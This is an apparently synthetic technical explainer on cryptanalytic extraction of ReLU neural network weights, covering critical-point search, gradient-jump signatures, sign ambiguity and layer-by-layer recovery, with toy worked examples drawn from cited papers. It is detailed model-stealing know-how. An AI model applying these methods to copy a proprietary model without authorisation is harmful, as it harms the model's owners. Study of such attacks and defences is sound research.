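# Recovering the weights of ReLU layers from the inputs at which neurons switch

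## What is being recovered, and with what access

In model extraction, an attacker reconstructs a machine-learning model from its outputs on inputs they choose, without seeing its parameters, the numbers produced by training. Companies that sell online access to a model, or ship it in obfuscated form inside a product, generally rely on the parameters staying secret. A competitor with a copy avoids the high cost of training, and anyone who has the parameters can much more easily construct inputs that fool the original model.

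A model can be copied by training an imitation on its answers, but if it is a neural network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), its weights can sometimes be recovered too. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces joined along creases, and the creases depend directly on the hidden weights. Since 2020, cryptanalysts have used this to compute the weights of some networks to dozens of bits of precision.

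### Flat pieces and creases

A fully connected network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, which makes it an affine map: a linear map plus a constant. Between one affine map and the next stands the ReLU, the function max(z, 0), which acts on each entry separately, passing positive values and replacing negative ones with zero. One row of a weight matrix, together with its bias and the ReLU behind it, makes up a neuron. With two hidden layers the whole network is

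f(x) = A3·ReLU(A2·ReLU(A1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

and deeper networks repeat the pattern. No ReLU follows the last map.

A neuron is on when its value before the ReLU is positive and off when that value is negative. The list of which neurons are on and which are off is the activation pattern of the input. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either passes its value unchanged or multiplies it by zero, and both operations are linear. Let D1 and D2 be diagonal matrices with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The formula becomes

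f(x) = A3·D2·(A2·D1·(A1·x + b1) + b2) + b3 = Γx + β, where Γ = A3·D2·A2·D1·A1.

A ReLU network with any number of layers acts as a single affine map wherever the pattern of active neurons is constant, because a product of constant matrices is a constant matrix. The slope Γ of this map can change only at a critical point, an input at which some neuron's value before the ReLU is exactly zero. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) bases its attack on these points.

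The running example is a network small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

z1 = 2x1 − x2 + 1

z2 = x1 + x2 − 2

f = 3·ReLU(z1) − 2·ReLU(z2)

The first neuron switches along the line 2x1 − x2 + 1 = 0 and the second along x1 + x2 = 2. The lines cross at (1/3, 5/3) and cut the plane into four regions, each with its own affine formula.

| z1 | z2 | f in that region | Example input | Output |
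| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | on | 4x1 − 5x2 + 7 | (2, 1) | 10 |
| on | off | 6x1 − 3x2 + 3 | (0, 0) | 3 |
| off | on | −2x1 − 2x2 + 4 | (0, 3) | −2 |
| off | off | 0 | (−1, 0) | 0 |

Both creases here are straight because there is only one hidden layer. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) explains that in deeper networks, only the first layer's neurons switch along flat hyperplanes. A later neuron's boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. Some switches also have no effect on the output f. For example, when every neuron in one layer is off, neurons in earlier layers can switch without changing f.

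### What no query can reveal

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function, and an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which set the network uses. For example, we can reorder the neurons in a layer if we reorder their weights to match. If we swap z1 and z2, and swap the 3 and the −2 with them, f stays the same.

The scale of each neuron's weights is also ambiguous. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. In the example, an attacker might recover z1 = 4x1 − 2x2 + 2 with an outgoing weight of 1.5, where the true network has 3. This recovery counts as correct because the two networks agree on every input.

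A negative factor changes the function. If the attacker has −z1 in place of z1, the copy returns 0 at the origin where the original returns 3. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the original and the flipped copy differ by 3·z1, which has no crease. Both functions bend by the same amount along the line z1 = 0, so an attacker who measures only the bend cannot tell which is right. Finding this missing bit, the neuron sign, is a large part of what makes these attacks difficult.

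Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, add two further changes that leave the output the same: merging two neurons that have identical weights and biases, and deleting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Other freedoms depend on the particular network. If an earlier neuron is off at every input where a later one is on, the weight between them never affects the output, and Rolnick and Körding point out that no attack can determine it. They show that such extra freedoms occur in a set of networks of positive measure, so they are not negligible exceptions. When Carlini and colleagues compared extracted weights with true ones, their procedure for lining up the two sets failed for some copies that matched the original to within 2^−45 on nearly all inputs. They suspected that reordering and rescaling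 do not account for every equivalence.

### When a copy counts as the same

Since the exact weights are out of reach even in principle, the goal has to refer to behaviour. Carlini and colleagues call two functions f and g (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set S of inputs if

Pr[ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ, for x drawn from S.

The copy's output differs from the original's by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs in S. An ideal attack with infinitely precise arithmetic would achieve ε = 0 and δ = 0.

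How well a copy matches f depends heavily on the choice of S. On the square where x1 and x2 both run from 0 to 2, the copy g = 3·ReLU(z1), which omits the second neuron, is exact on the half where x1 + x2 ≤ 2. Its error on the other half reaches a maximum of 4 at the corner (2, 2), so g is both (0, 1/2)-equivalent and (4, 0)-equivalent to f. On the smaller square from 0 to 1, z1 is never negative and z2 is never positive, so the affine function 6x1 − 3x2 + 3, which has no neurons, is a perfect copy.

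*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes functional equivalence from two weaker goals. Fidelity means agreeing with the original network on some distribution of inputs, including its mistakes, while task accuracy means only doing the task well. A copy trained to imitate the original can be accurate, but randomness in training limits its fidelity. In one experiment, a copy trained on the original's own training set agreed with it on about 93.4% of test inputs. Exceeding that limit requires computing the weights directly.

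No method can efficiently recover every ReLU network. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks with one hidden layer of 3k neurons whose output is nonzero only in a tiny region of the input space. If each input coordinate can take p values, finding that region can require on the order of p^k queries, or roughly 2^80 for 30 neurons and 8-bit pixels. Every practical attack therefore assumes that its target is not built this way. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a mild form of the problem in their trained networks, where some neurons were almost always off. An attacker with a limited number of queries will miss such a neuron, and the copy will be slightly wrong wherever that neuron turns on.

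### What the attacker may do

The target appears to the attacker as an oracle, which answers chosen inputs and reveals nothing else, neither how long a computation took nor how much power it drew. Carlini and colleagues intended this to cover prediction services, obfuscated models and cryptographic protocols that evaluate a hidden model. On top of that they made six assumptions:

- The attacker knows the architecture, meaning the number of layers and the width of each.
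- The attacker may submit any vector of real numbers, including ones that no camera or sensor would produce.
- The oracle returns the network's output as it stands, without rounding it or reducing it to the name of a class.
- The network computes in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic.
- The output is a single number. This costs nothing, because an attacker facing several outputs can ignore all but one.
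- Every activation function is a ReLU.

They regarded only the last assumption, that the activations are ReLUs, as fundamental, because a smooth activation function has no creases to find. They expected later work to relax many of the others. The toy network shows why the second assumption, that the attacker can query any input, matters. An attacker confined to the unit square would see one affine function and no sign of either neuron.

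The third assumption has the most gradations. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish five kinds of answer, from least to most informative: the winning class alone, the winning class with its probability, the top few classes with their probabilities, all the probabilities, and the raw output. The first is the hard-label setting and the last is the raw-output setting. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their kind of attack also works with all the probabilities, because the function that turns raw outputs into probabilities is smooth and leaves the creases visible.

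Later work has mostly kept these conditions. Chen and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a closely related activation function, but still assumed a known architecture, free choice of inputs and 64-bit arithmetic. Judging by its title, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) relaxes the architecture requirement. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the polynomial-time attacks still depend on high-precision models and work only on relatively small or simple architectures, which excludes the 16-bit convolutional networks studied in that paper.

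### The comparison with block ciphers

Carlini and colleagues presented model extraction as a form of cryptanalysis. A block cipher scrambles a fixed-size block of data through a series of rounds under a secret key. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the adversary picks inputs, observes the encrypted outputs and tries to work out the key. Model extraction has the same form, with weights in place of the key and layers in place of the rounds. It also borrows its main tool from differential cryptanalysis, which compares the outputs for two inputs that differ by a small, known amount. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, whereas people who train networks aim only for accuracy, so Carlini and colleagues would have found it surprising if networks did resist. The comparison is inexact in three ways. A cryptographer can claim a break by telling a cipher's output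 apart from random data, but an extraction has to recover parameters. A network also typically maps a large input to a small output, so many inputs share an answer, which makes it more like a message authentication code than a cipher. The difference that causes the most trouble in practice is that ciphers use exact finite arithmetic while networks use rounded real numbers, so an attacker's small errors in one layer carry over into the next.

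### Work before 2020

The problem is almost thirty years older than the attack. Chen and colleagues credit Eric Baum with introducing it in 1991, in a paper on learning neural networks from examples and queries. Queries matter because fitting a network to a fixed list of inputs and outputs can be hard. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Blum and Rivest that deciding whether some three-neuron network fits such a list is NP-complete, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. An attacker who chooses the inputs can avoid lists that make the problem hard.

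Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that if a network uses tanh, a smooth S-shaped activation function, the function it computes determines its architecture and weights up to trivial equivalences. His theorem assumes perfect knowledge of the output, but an attacker has only finitely many answers of limited precision. In 2005, Lowd and Meek recovered functionally equivalent copies of linear models from class labels alone, but these models have no hidden neurons to recover.

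*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) introduced the use of creases. It considers services that explain a decision by returning the gradient of the output with respect to the input. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer of h neurons, it proves that about h·log h queries are enough to make an exact copy, regardless of the input dimension. The theorem requires linearly independent weight vectors and leaves out biases, so as stated it does not cover even the toy network. The paper also shows how to approximate the gradients from ordinary outputs, which multiplies the number of queries by the input dimension.

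Jagielski and colleagues turned this into a working attack that uses only ordinary queries. It estimates gradients from differences between 64-bit outputs, although Canales-Martínez and colleagues later described it as relying on leaked gradients. Against image classifiers with one hidden layer and 12,500 to 100,000 parameters, it needed between 2^17.2 and 2^20.2 queries. The copies of the smaller networks gave the same label as the original on all 10,000 test images, and those of the largest differed on about two. Jagielski and colleagues explained that the attack was limited to networks with one hidden layer because, in a deeper network, an attacker cannot tell from a critical point which layer it belongs to and has only indirect control over what enters a later layer, and because numerical errors grow from one layer to the next.

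Rolnick and Körding proved that, for almost all networks that meet certain conditions, the arrangement of creases determines the architecture and the hidden weights up to order and scale. The main condition is that the boundaries of any two connected neurons intersect. Unlike the 2020 attack, their algorithm does not require the architecture as input. The implementation fell short of the theoretical result. It recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, but the second layer only in two-layer networks, sometimes with a few weights missing. When Carlini and colleagues ran it for comparison, it used 2^22 queries on a network of 210 parameters and failed in all ten attempts on one with 420. Their own attack was the first to extract complete networks with up to three hidden layers, though these networks were narrow.

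### Hiding only the middle

All of these attacks treat the whole network as secret. A designer can instead publish most of the layers and run a few consecutive ones inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the device's owner cannot read. Those layers form the shielded block. The public layers before it are the prefix and the public layers after it are the tail, so that f(x) = tail(block(prefix(x))). Whoever controls the device also sees the boundary activations, the values that pass into and out of the block, unless the designer masks them. The most similar setup in the black-box literature is that of Canales-Martínez and colleagues, who divide a half-extracted network into a recovered part, the layer under attack and an unknown remainder. A public prefix gives the attacker the recovered part without extraction work or accumulated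 error, and a public tail replaces the unknown remainder with a known one. The public tail also removes some of the freedom in the recovered weights. If the 3 and the −2 of the toy network are public, a copy with z1 doubled no longer fits, because it would need a weight of 1.5 where the public weight is 3. The order and scale of neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights both lie inside the block remain arbitrary.

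## Finding inputs where a neuron switches

The attack computes every weight from critical points, so the attacker must first find some, which they can do by searching along random lines in the input space. The critical points of a neuron form a surface with one dimension fewer than that space. A random input has probability zero of landing exactly on the surface, but a random line can pass through it, and the attacker can then narrow down where.

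### Searching along a line

The attacker picks a random starting input u and a random direction v and queries only inputs of the form u + tv, so the output is a function of the single number t. Its graph consists of straight pieces, and each bend is a point where some neuron switches.

In the toy network, take the horizontal line x2 = 1, so that t is simply x1. The two neurons have the values z1 = 2t and z2 = t − 1, and the output is

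f(t) = 0 for t ≤ 0, 6t for 0 ≤ t ≤ 1, and 4t + 2 for t ≥ 1.

The bends at t = 0 and t = 1 correspond to the critical points (0, 1) and (1, 1). The attacker does not know this formula but can measure the slope at any t by querying two inputs very close together and dividing the change in output by the distance between them.

The basic search in the 2020 attack of Carlini and colleagues compares the slopes at the two ends of an interval. If they differ, the interval contains a bend, so the attacker halves it and repeats the comparison on each half. If they agree, the attacker drops the interval. The slopes at t = −3 and t = 4 are 0 and 4. At the midpoint, t = 0.5, the slope is 6, which differs from both, so each half contains a bend. Each further halving adds one bit of precision, and locating the bend at t = 0 to within a millionth takes about 22 more halvings.

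An interval can contain bends even if the slopes at its two ends are equal. On a line in the direction (5, 4), the toy output is flat both where the two neurons are off and where they are both on, so the basic search would drop the interval and miss both switches. In a random direction, the changes in slope at two bends will almost never cancel exactly.

In a network with one hidden layer, an attacker can find an input where each neuron switches by searching along a single line, if it is long enough. Jagielski and colleagues point out that each neuron's value changes at a constant rate along the line, so each neuron switches exactly once unless the line is parallel to its boundary. For h neurons, they let t run from −h² to h², which should be long enough with high probability. In deeper networks, a later neuron's value can rise and fall along the line as earlier neurons switch, so it may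 cross zero several times or not at all, and the attacker has to try many lines.

### Predicting the bend from both ends

Jagielski and colleagues found a way to skip most of the halving, which Carlini and colleagues then applied to deep networks. Suppose an interval from a to b contains exactly one bend. The graph then has two straight pieces, and the output and slope at each end are enough to draw both. Writing m_a and m_b for the end slopes, the pieces meet at

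t* = a + (f(b) − f(a) − (b − a)·m_b) / (m_a − m_b),

where the output should be f(a) + m_a·(t* − a). The attacker queries t* and compares. If the real output matches the prediction, t* counts as a critical point. If it does not, more than one neuron has switched, and the attacker halves the interval and tries again. The whole test takes five queries: two at each end and one at t*. The number does not grow with the precision required, and Jagielski and colleagues obtained more than 20 bits this way.

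In the left half of the toy line, the output is 0 with slope 0 at t = −3 and 3 with slope 6 at t = 0.5. The formula therefore gives t* = 0 and a predicted output of 0, which is correct. In the right half, the lines 6t and 4t + 2 meet at t* = 1 with a predicted output of 6, which is also correct. Locating both switches exactly took ten queries in total.

The same test fails if the attacker applies it to the whole interval from −3 to 4 without halving it first. The left piece is the line 0 and the right piece is the line 4t + 2. They meet at t* = −0.5, where the predicted output is 0. The real output there is also 0, so the point passes the test, although no neuron switches near it. The attacker records a false critical point and misses both real ones.

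Carlini and colleagues called this failure of the check pathological and reported that it does not occur in practice. However, the toy example does not depend on a coincidence. If an interval contains exactly two bends and they turn the graph in opposite directions, the two outer lines cross outside the stretch between the bends, where the graph still follows one of them. This happens on almost every line in the toy network because the outgoing weights, 3 and −2, have opposite signs. If the second weight were +2, the lines would meet at t = 0.25, where the predicted output would be 0 and the real output 1.5, and the check would catch the error.

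Canales-Martínez and colleagues fix this by adding two conditions. The candidate must lie inside the interval, and the slopes just to its left and right must differ. At t = −0.5 both slopes are 0, so their version rejects the point, halves the interval and finds the true bends. They also compare the output at the midpoint with the average of the outputs at the two ends, and check the slopes there, before they accept that an interval has no bends.

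Later attacks still use this search. Chen and colleagues apply it to networks whose neurons scale negative values down instead of blocking them, since it requires only that the output be piecewise linear.

### How many points are enough

At this stage, the attacker can collect enough points to cover every neuron, but cannot tell from a bend which neuron switched. The weight-recovery step has to determine that.

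Carlini and colleagues estimate the number of points needed with the coupon collector's argument. If there are N neurons and each new point is equally likely to belong to any of them, the first few points nearly always reveal new neurons, but the last missing neuron takes N further points on average. Adding up the waiting times for all the neurons gives roughly N log N points. With well over that number, the attacker should have at least two points for every neuron, which the next step needs to recognise points that belong to the same neuron. The image classifier that Canales-Martínez and colleagues worked with has eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, so N is 2,048 and N log N is about 15,600.

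Some neurons are harder to hit than others, although the N log N argument assumes they are all equally easy. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, measured how often a search found each neuron. They used only class labels, but their search also starts from pairs of random inputs. If a neuron is on for a random input with probability p, two independent inputs leave it in different states with probability 2p(1 − p). When they do, the neuron must switch somewhere on the line between them. After a million points, each neuron's share of the points was closely proportional to this probability. The search therefore finds a neuron that is on for one input in a thousand about 250 times less often than one that is on for half of them. If a neuron accounts for one point in a million, the attacker will need about a million points to hit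 it once, even if N log N is much smaller.

Attackers don't have to decide in advance how many critical points to collect. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes attacks that search for more critical points if some neuron's weights are still incomplete.

Once the first layers are known, a new line will still cross the boundaries of their neurons, and a plain search would use queries to find those bends again. Carlini and colleagues instead compute these crossings from the recovered layers, cut the line at each one, and search only the pieces in between. If z1 were already known in the toy network, the attacker could calculate that it switches at t = 0 and search to the left and right of that point. This works even before the attacker knows the neuron's sign, because z1 and −z1 are zero at the same inputs. The recovered layers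 must be accurate, however, since a cut in the wrong place leaves the old bend inside one of the pieces.

### Following one neuron's boundary

Searching along random lines gives a mix of critical points from all neurons. Sometimes the attacker wants many points for one neuron, spread over regions where different earlier neurons are on. Carlini and colleagues use such points to test guesses about neuron signs, and find them by starting from one critical point and moving along the neuron's boundary.

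Beyond the first layer this boundary has corners, and Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020), in *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call it a bent critical hyperplane. To see one, add a second-layer neuron to the toy network:

z3 = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 3

Where only z1 is on, z3 is zero along the line x2 = 2x1 − 2. Where z1 and z2 are both on, z3 is zero along the vertical line x1 = 4/3, and where only z2 is on, it is zero along x1 + x2 = 5. The three pieces join at (4/3, 2/3) and (4/3, 11/3).

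Suppose the attacker has recovered the first layer and found the critical point (0, −2) of z3. The slopes on the two sides of the boundary differ only in the direction perpendicular to it, so measuring that difference shows which directions run along the boundary. One of them is (1, 2). The attacker can use the recovered first layer to compute where the boundary bends, without any queries. Moving from (0, −2) in the direction (1, 2), z2 reaches zero after 4/3 of a step, at (4/3, 2/3). Every input on the path up to that point is a critical point of z3. Continuing straight on would leave the boundary, since z3 is 2 at (2, 2).

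At the corner two neurons are at zero together, and the attacker has to find where the boundary of z3 goes next. In principle, searching along a line parallel to the boundary of z2 and just beyond it will find the continuation. To cope better with small numerical errors, Carlini and colleagues instead search along the edges of a small square around the corner. The edges should have exactly four crossings, two with the earlier neuron's boundary and two with the boundary being followed. They keep doubling the square until its edges also cross another neuron's boundary. They then take the largest square with only four crossings, discard the two that belong to the earlier neuron, and continue from the new point on the boundary being followed. A square reaching 1/3 to each side of (4/3, 2/3) meets the boundary of z3 at (7/6, 1/3), where the attacker came from, and at (4/3, 1), where the next piece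 begins.

Over a long walk, small errors in the measured direction would carry the attacker off the boundary. To prevent this, Carlini and colleagues first take a shorter step, search across the boundary to find its exact position there, and use that point to set the direction for the rest of the walk.

In two dimensions, the boundary continues in only one direction after each corner. With d0 inputs, the boundary has d0 − 1 dimensions, and choosing a direction at random wastes many queries. Carlini and colleagues want a fully diverse collection of points, meaning that every neuron in the previous layer is on for at least one point and off for at least one other. They therefore look for a neuron that has been in the same state at every point so far, and choose the direction that brings it closest to switching from 1,000 random directions along the boundary. They report that choosing directions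 carefully reduces the number of queries by several orders of magnitude.

### Neurons that almost never switch

All of these searches require the neuron to switch somewhere in the region searched. For a first-layer neuron, searching along a longer line is usually enough to find a switch. In later layers a longer line may not help, because the inputs to those layers come out of ReLUs and can never be negative. For example, a neuron with pre-activation ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) + 1 is always on, and one with pre-activation −ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) − 1 is always off, so neither has a critical point.

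Trained networks contain less extreme cases, which slow the search. For the image classifier with 2,048 neurons, Canales-Martínez and colleagues needed about 110 seconds per neuron to find the 200 critical points they used to determine its sign, compared with 10 seconds in a similar network with random weights. They attribute the difference to neurons that are always or almost always off and to the smaller range of changes an attacker can produce inside the trained network. Within the seventh hidden layer, the search typically took around 130 seconds per neuron, but one neuron took 597 seconds.

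Missing a neuron that is almost always off does little harm, because the copy is wrong only on inputs that turn that neuron on. If none of a million random inputs turned a neuron on, leaving it out will probably affect about one in a million inputs of the same kind, or fewer. This estimate does not apply if the attacker cares about a different set of inputs.

The literature disagrees about what happens when the attacker misses a neuron that is always on. Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected the copy to remain very close, because such a neuron behaves linearly and the next layer's weights should absorb it. Ito and colleagues argue that a single one can stop the attack. An attacker who has never seen the neuron switch has to leave it out, so its output, which changes from input to input, is missing from the equations for the next layer. The weights computed there are wrong even with perfect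 arithmetic, and the error passes on to later layers. This argument seems stronger, because the missing term is a linear function of the inputs to the neuron's layer, whereas the copy's next layer receives only the other neurons' outputs, and many of those neurons are off. In general, it cannot reconstruct the missing term from those outputs. Ito and colleagues studied the hard-label setting, but the same term would be missing when the attacker receives raw outputs.

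How often this matters depends on depth. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found always-on neurons only in networks with fresh random weights and never after training, but their classifier had only eight hidden layers. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks, with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, on two standard sets of small images. In each layer they looked for the neuron most rarely on and the neuron most rarely off, and the probabilities of these rare states shrank exponentially with depth. The number of queries needed to see every neuron switch therefore grows exponentially with depth. They instead work out a stuck neuron's effect from the critical points of the next layer, which are easier to find. The resulting copy is correct as long as the neuron stays in its usual state.

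## Reading a neuron's weights from its switching points

After the search, the attacker has a collection of critical points but doesn't know which neuron switches at each. The slope of the output changes at each point, and the attacker can use that change to compute the switching neuron's incoming weights up to a common factor. Milli et al. and Jagielski et al. had already done this for networks with one hidden layer. Carlini et al. reformulated the calculation so that it also works in deeper networks.

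### The jump in the gradient

If no other neuron is exactly zero at a critical point of a first-layer neuron, then close enough to that point, every other neuron keeps its state on both sides of the boundary. The gradient of the output, meaning its slopes along all the input coordinates, is the sum of c·w over the first-layer neurons that are on, where w is the list of a neuron's incoming weights and c is the rate at which the network's output changes with that neuron's output.

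If we subtract the gradient on the side where the neuron is off from the gradient on the side where it is on, the terms of all the other neurons cancel, and only the switching neuron's term is left:

gradient (on) − gradient (off) = c·w

At the critical point (0, 1) of the toy network, z1 is zero and z2 is off. The output is constant to the left, with gradient (0, 0), and equals 6x1 − 3x2 + 3 to the right, with gradient (6, −3). The gradient jumps by (6, −3) = 3·(2, −1), which is the first neuron's outgoing weight times its incoming weights. At (1, 1), where z2 switches, z1 is on and contributes (6, −3) to the gradient on both sides. The gradient goes from (6, −3) to (4, −5), so z1's contribution cancels in the difference, leaving a jump of (−2, −2) = −2·(1, 1).

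In a deeper network, c depends on the weights of the later layers and on which of their neurons are on. None of those neurons switches near the point, so c is the same on both sides. At another critical point of the same neuron, c may well differ, but w stays the same.

### Signature and bias

The attacker doesn't know c, but c multiplies every entry of the jump, so dividing one entry by another cancels it. Canales-Martínez and colleagues define a neuron's signature as its weights divided by the first weight. The jump (6, −3) and the true weights (2, −1) both give the signature (1, −1/2).

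Dividing by the first weight works badly when that weight is close to zero, because its relative error is then large and the division spreads that error to every other weight. In practice, Carlini and colleagues choose a better weight to divide by.

The bias follows from the position of the critical point. The neuron's value there is zero, so w·x + b = 0 and b = −w·x. With the signature (1, −1/2) and the point (0, 1), the bias is 1/2. The attacker now has

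x1 − x2/2 + 1/2

which is exactly half of z1. The same steps at (1, 1) give the signature (1, 1) and the bias −2, so here the attacker recovers z2 itself.

These results do not include the neuron's sign. When the input crosses the switching point (1, 1) from left to right, the gradient changes by (−2, −2). This could be because a neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) turned on or because one with incoming weights (−1, −1) turned off. The outgoing weight is −2 and the signature is (1, 1) in both cases, so the attacker needs a separate procedure to determine the sign.

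### Measuring the jump with queries

To measure the two gradients separately, the attacker would have to step away from the boundary and then take a much smaller step to measure the slope. In floating-point arithmetic the very small step costs precision. Carlini and colleagues avoid it by stepping in opposite directions from the critical point, which amounts to measuring a second difference:

S(Δ) = f(x + Δ) + f(x − Δ) − 2f(x)

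For an affine function S is always zero, because the rise on one side equals the fall on the other. Every neuron that keeps its state therefore drops out. The switching neuron has the value w·Δ at one end and −w·Δ at the other, and its ReLU passes whichever is positive. As Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, restate the result, up to a constant that depends on the step size,

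S(Δ) = c·|w·Δ|.

At (0, 1), a step of ε along x1 gives S = 6ε and a step of ε along x2 gives S = 3ε. The second weight is therefore half the size of the first, but because S is an absolute value, the attacker can't yet tell whether the two have the same sign. To find out, they step by ε along both coordinates at once, which would give 9ε if the signs matched and 3ε if they differed. The result is 3ε, so the ratio of the second weight to the first is −1/2. Repeating this comparison for each coordinate determines all the signs within the signature relative to one another, but leaves the signature's overall sign unknown.

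For a network with 784 inputs, such as one that processes small greyscale images of digits, the method takes 784 single steps and 783 combined ones. Each step requires two queries and f(x) requires one more, for a total of 3,135 queries per critical point.

All of this assumes that no second neuron switches between x − Δ and x + Δ. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* gives the exact condition. Another neuron in the same layer, with value z at the critical point, switches inside the step only if |z| is smaller than the change that Δ produces in it. At (0, 1) the value of z2 is −1 and the combined step changes it by 2ε, so any ε below 1/2 is safe. The paper also reports how often a step crosses two first-layer boundaries in six networks deliberately trained so that their first-layer neurons have similar weights. At step sizes of 10^−4.5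 and below, no step did so, with at least 116,254 tested in each network. At 10^−3, between 19 and 10,385 steps per network did. A small enough step isolates one neuron even when others closely resemble it, if the oracle's answers are precise enough to measure differences over that distance.

### Using all the outputs

Carlini and colleagues use only one of the network's outputs. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, use all the outputs. With several outputs, the slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input. In any region where the activation pattern is constant, the Jacobian equals L·D·R. R maps changes in the input to changes in the layer's values before its ReLUs, D is the layer's diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, and L maps changes in the values after those ReLUs to changes in the outputs. Crossing one neuron's boundary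 changes a single diagonal entry of D, so the difference between the Jacobians on the two sides is that neuron's column of L times its row of R.

Suppose the toy network had a second output, ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2). At (0, 1) the jump would be a matrix with the rows (6, −3) and (2, −1). Both rows are multiples of z1's incoming weights, so the attacker would get two measurements of the signature from the same queries. The columns, (6, 2) and (−3, −1), are multiples of (3, 1), the weights that connect z1 to the two outputs.

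An attacker who knows the preceding layers can use the rows to recover a neuron's incoming weights in any layer. The columns equal the outgoing weights, up to a factor, only for neurons in the last hidden layer. For earlier neurons, the columns mix the weights of all later layers. Abad and colleagues concede that the extra information from the columns does not directly strengthen a complete extraction. The repeated rows are more useful because averaging them reduces the effect of rounding.

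### Deeper layers

An attacker who has recovered the first layer, signs included, can calculate the values that enter the second. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. The attacker then repeats the attack on the remaining layers, but with less control over their inputs. The attacker can change one coordinate of x and keep the rest fixed, but this usually changes many of the first layer's outputs together, and those outputs are the second layer's inputs.

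The attacker therefore moves x in random directions and works out what each move does. Near the critical point the recovered layers act as a single affine map, with a known matrix M, so a step Δ changes the inputs of the layer under attack by h = M·Δ. No queries are needed to compute h. The second difference becomes c·|w·h|, and the attacker finds the relative signs as before, by combining each direction with one fixed reference direction. Calling the measured values with their signs y1, y2 and so on, they obtain one equation per direction:

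w·h1 = y1, w·h2 = y2, …

If the system has at least as many independent equations as unknown weights, it determines w up to the unknown factor c, which is absorbed into w. Carlini and colleagues write the system with the hidden values instead of their changes. The two forms differ only by a constant, the neuron's bias.

This example applies the method to the toy network's earlier second-layer neuron, z3 = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) − 3, with the output now set to 2·ReLU(z3). At (4/3, 1), z3 is zero and both first-layer neurons are on. The table shows what the attacker calculates and measures for three steps of size ε.

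| Step in the input | Change in z1 and z2 (calculated) | Second difference (measured) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε·(1, 1) | ε·(1, 2) | 6ε |
| ε·(1, −1) | ε·(3, 0) | 6ε |
| ε·(2, 0), the sum of both | ε·(4, 2) | 12ε |

Since 12 = 6 + 6, the first two measurements have the same sign. The equations are therefore w1 + 2·w2 = 6 and 3·w1 = 6. Their solution is w = (2, 2), which gives the signature (1, 1). The hidden values at the point are 8/3 and 1/3, which sum to 3, so the bias is −3. The signature and the bias both match the definition of z3.

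The factors left over from the first layer cause no problem here. Suppose the attacker's copy contains z1/2, as the signature (1, −1/2) produces. Because this hidden value is half its true size, the equations return a weight twice as large, and the attacker finds z3 with the signature (1, 1/2) and the bias −3/2. That is half of z3 written in terms of z1/2 and z2, so the scale error carries over to the next layer. Any reordering of the neurons also carries over. The output layer has no ReLU, so the attacker can solve for its weights directly from answers they already have, and those weights restore the original scale.

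### Missing entries and how to merge them

At (0, −2), z3 is also zero, but z2 is off. Small steps from this point leave z2's output, the second hidden value, at zero, so w2 cannot affect any measurement. The attacker recovers only the first entry, a result called a partial signature.

Nearly every critical point in a deeper layer reveals only some of the neuron's weights, about half on average, because about half the neurons in the previous layer are off at any given input. An input that turned on the whole previous layer would reveal all the weights at once, but Carlini and colleagues point out that such an input does not exist in general. Instead they combine several critical points of the same neuron, at which different neurons in the previous layer are on.

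Take a neuron with the five incoming weights (2, −1, 4, 3, −2). Two of its critical points might give these partial signatures, with a dash for each weight whose neuron is off:

(6, −3, –, 9, –) and (−1, 1/2, −2, –, 1)

Each is the true list of weights times an unknown factor, so the two must be proportional wherever both have an entry. They share the first two. The ratio of the first entry to the second is −2 in both lists, and multiplying the second list by −6 brings it to the same scale as the first. The merged result is

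(6, −3, 12, 9, −6)

which is three times the true weights, although the attacker never saw all five neurons on at once.

The attacker can also use this comparison to tell whether two points belong to the same neuron. If the second list had begun with (−1, 2), no single factor would have matched both entries, so the attacker would have known that the points came from different neurons. The test needs at least two shared entries, because some factor can always match a single one. It also assumes that no two neurons in the layer have proportional weights on the entries compared. Real-valued weights are very unlikely to be proportional by chance, and each additional shared entry makes this less likely.

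An attacker can join two partial signatures that have no weights in common by using a third that overlaps both. In the toy network, z3 is zero at (0, 5) with only z2 on, so that point reveals only the second weight, and (0, −2) reveals only the first. The attacker can't determine the weights' relative size until they find a point like (4/3, 1), where both neurons feeding z3 are on.

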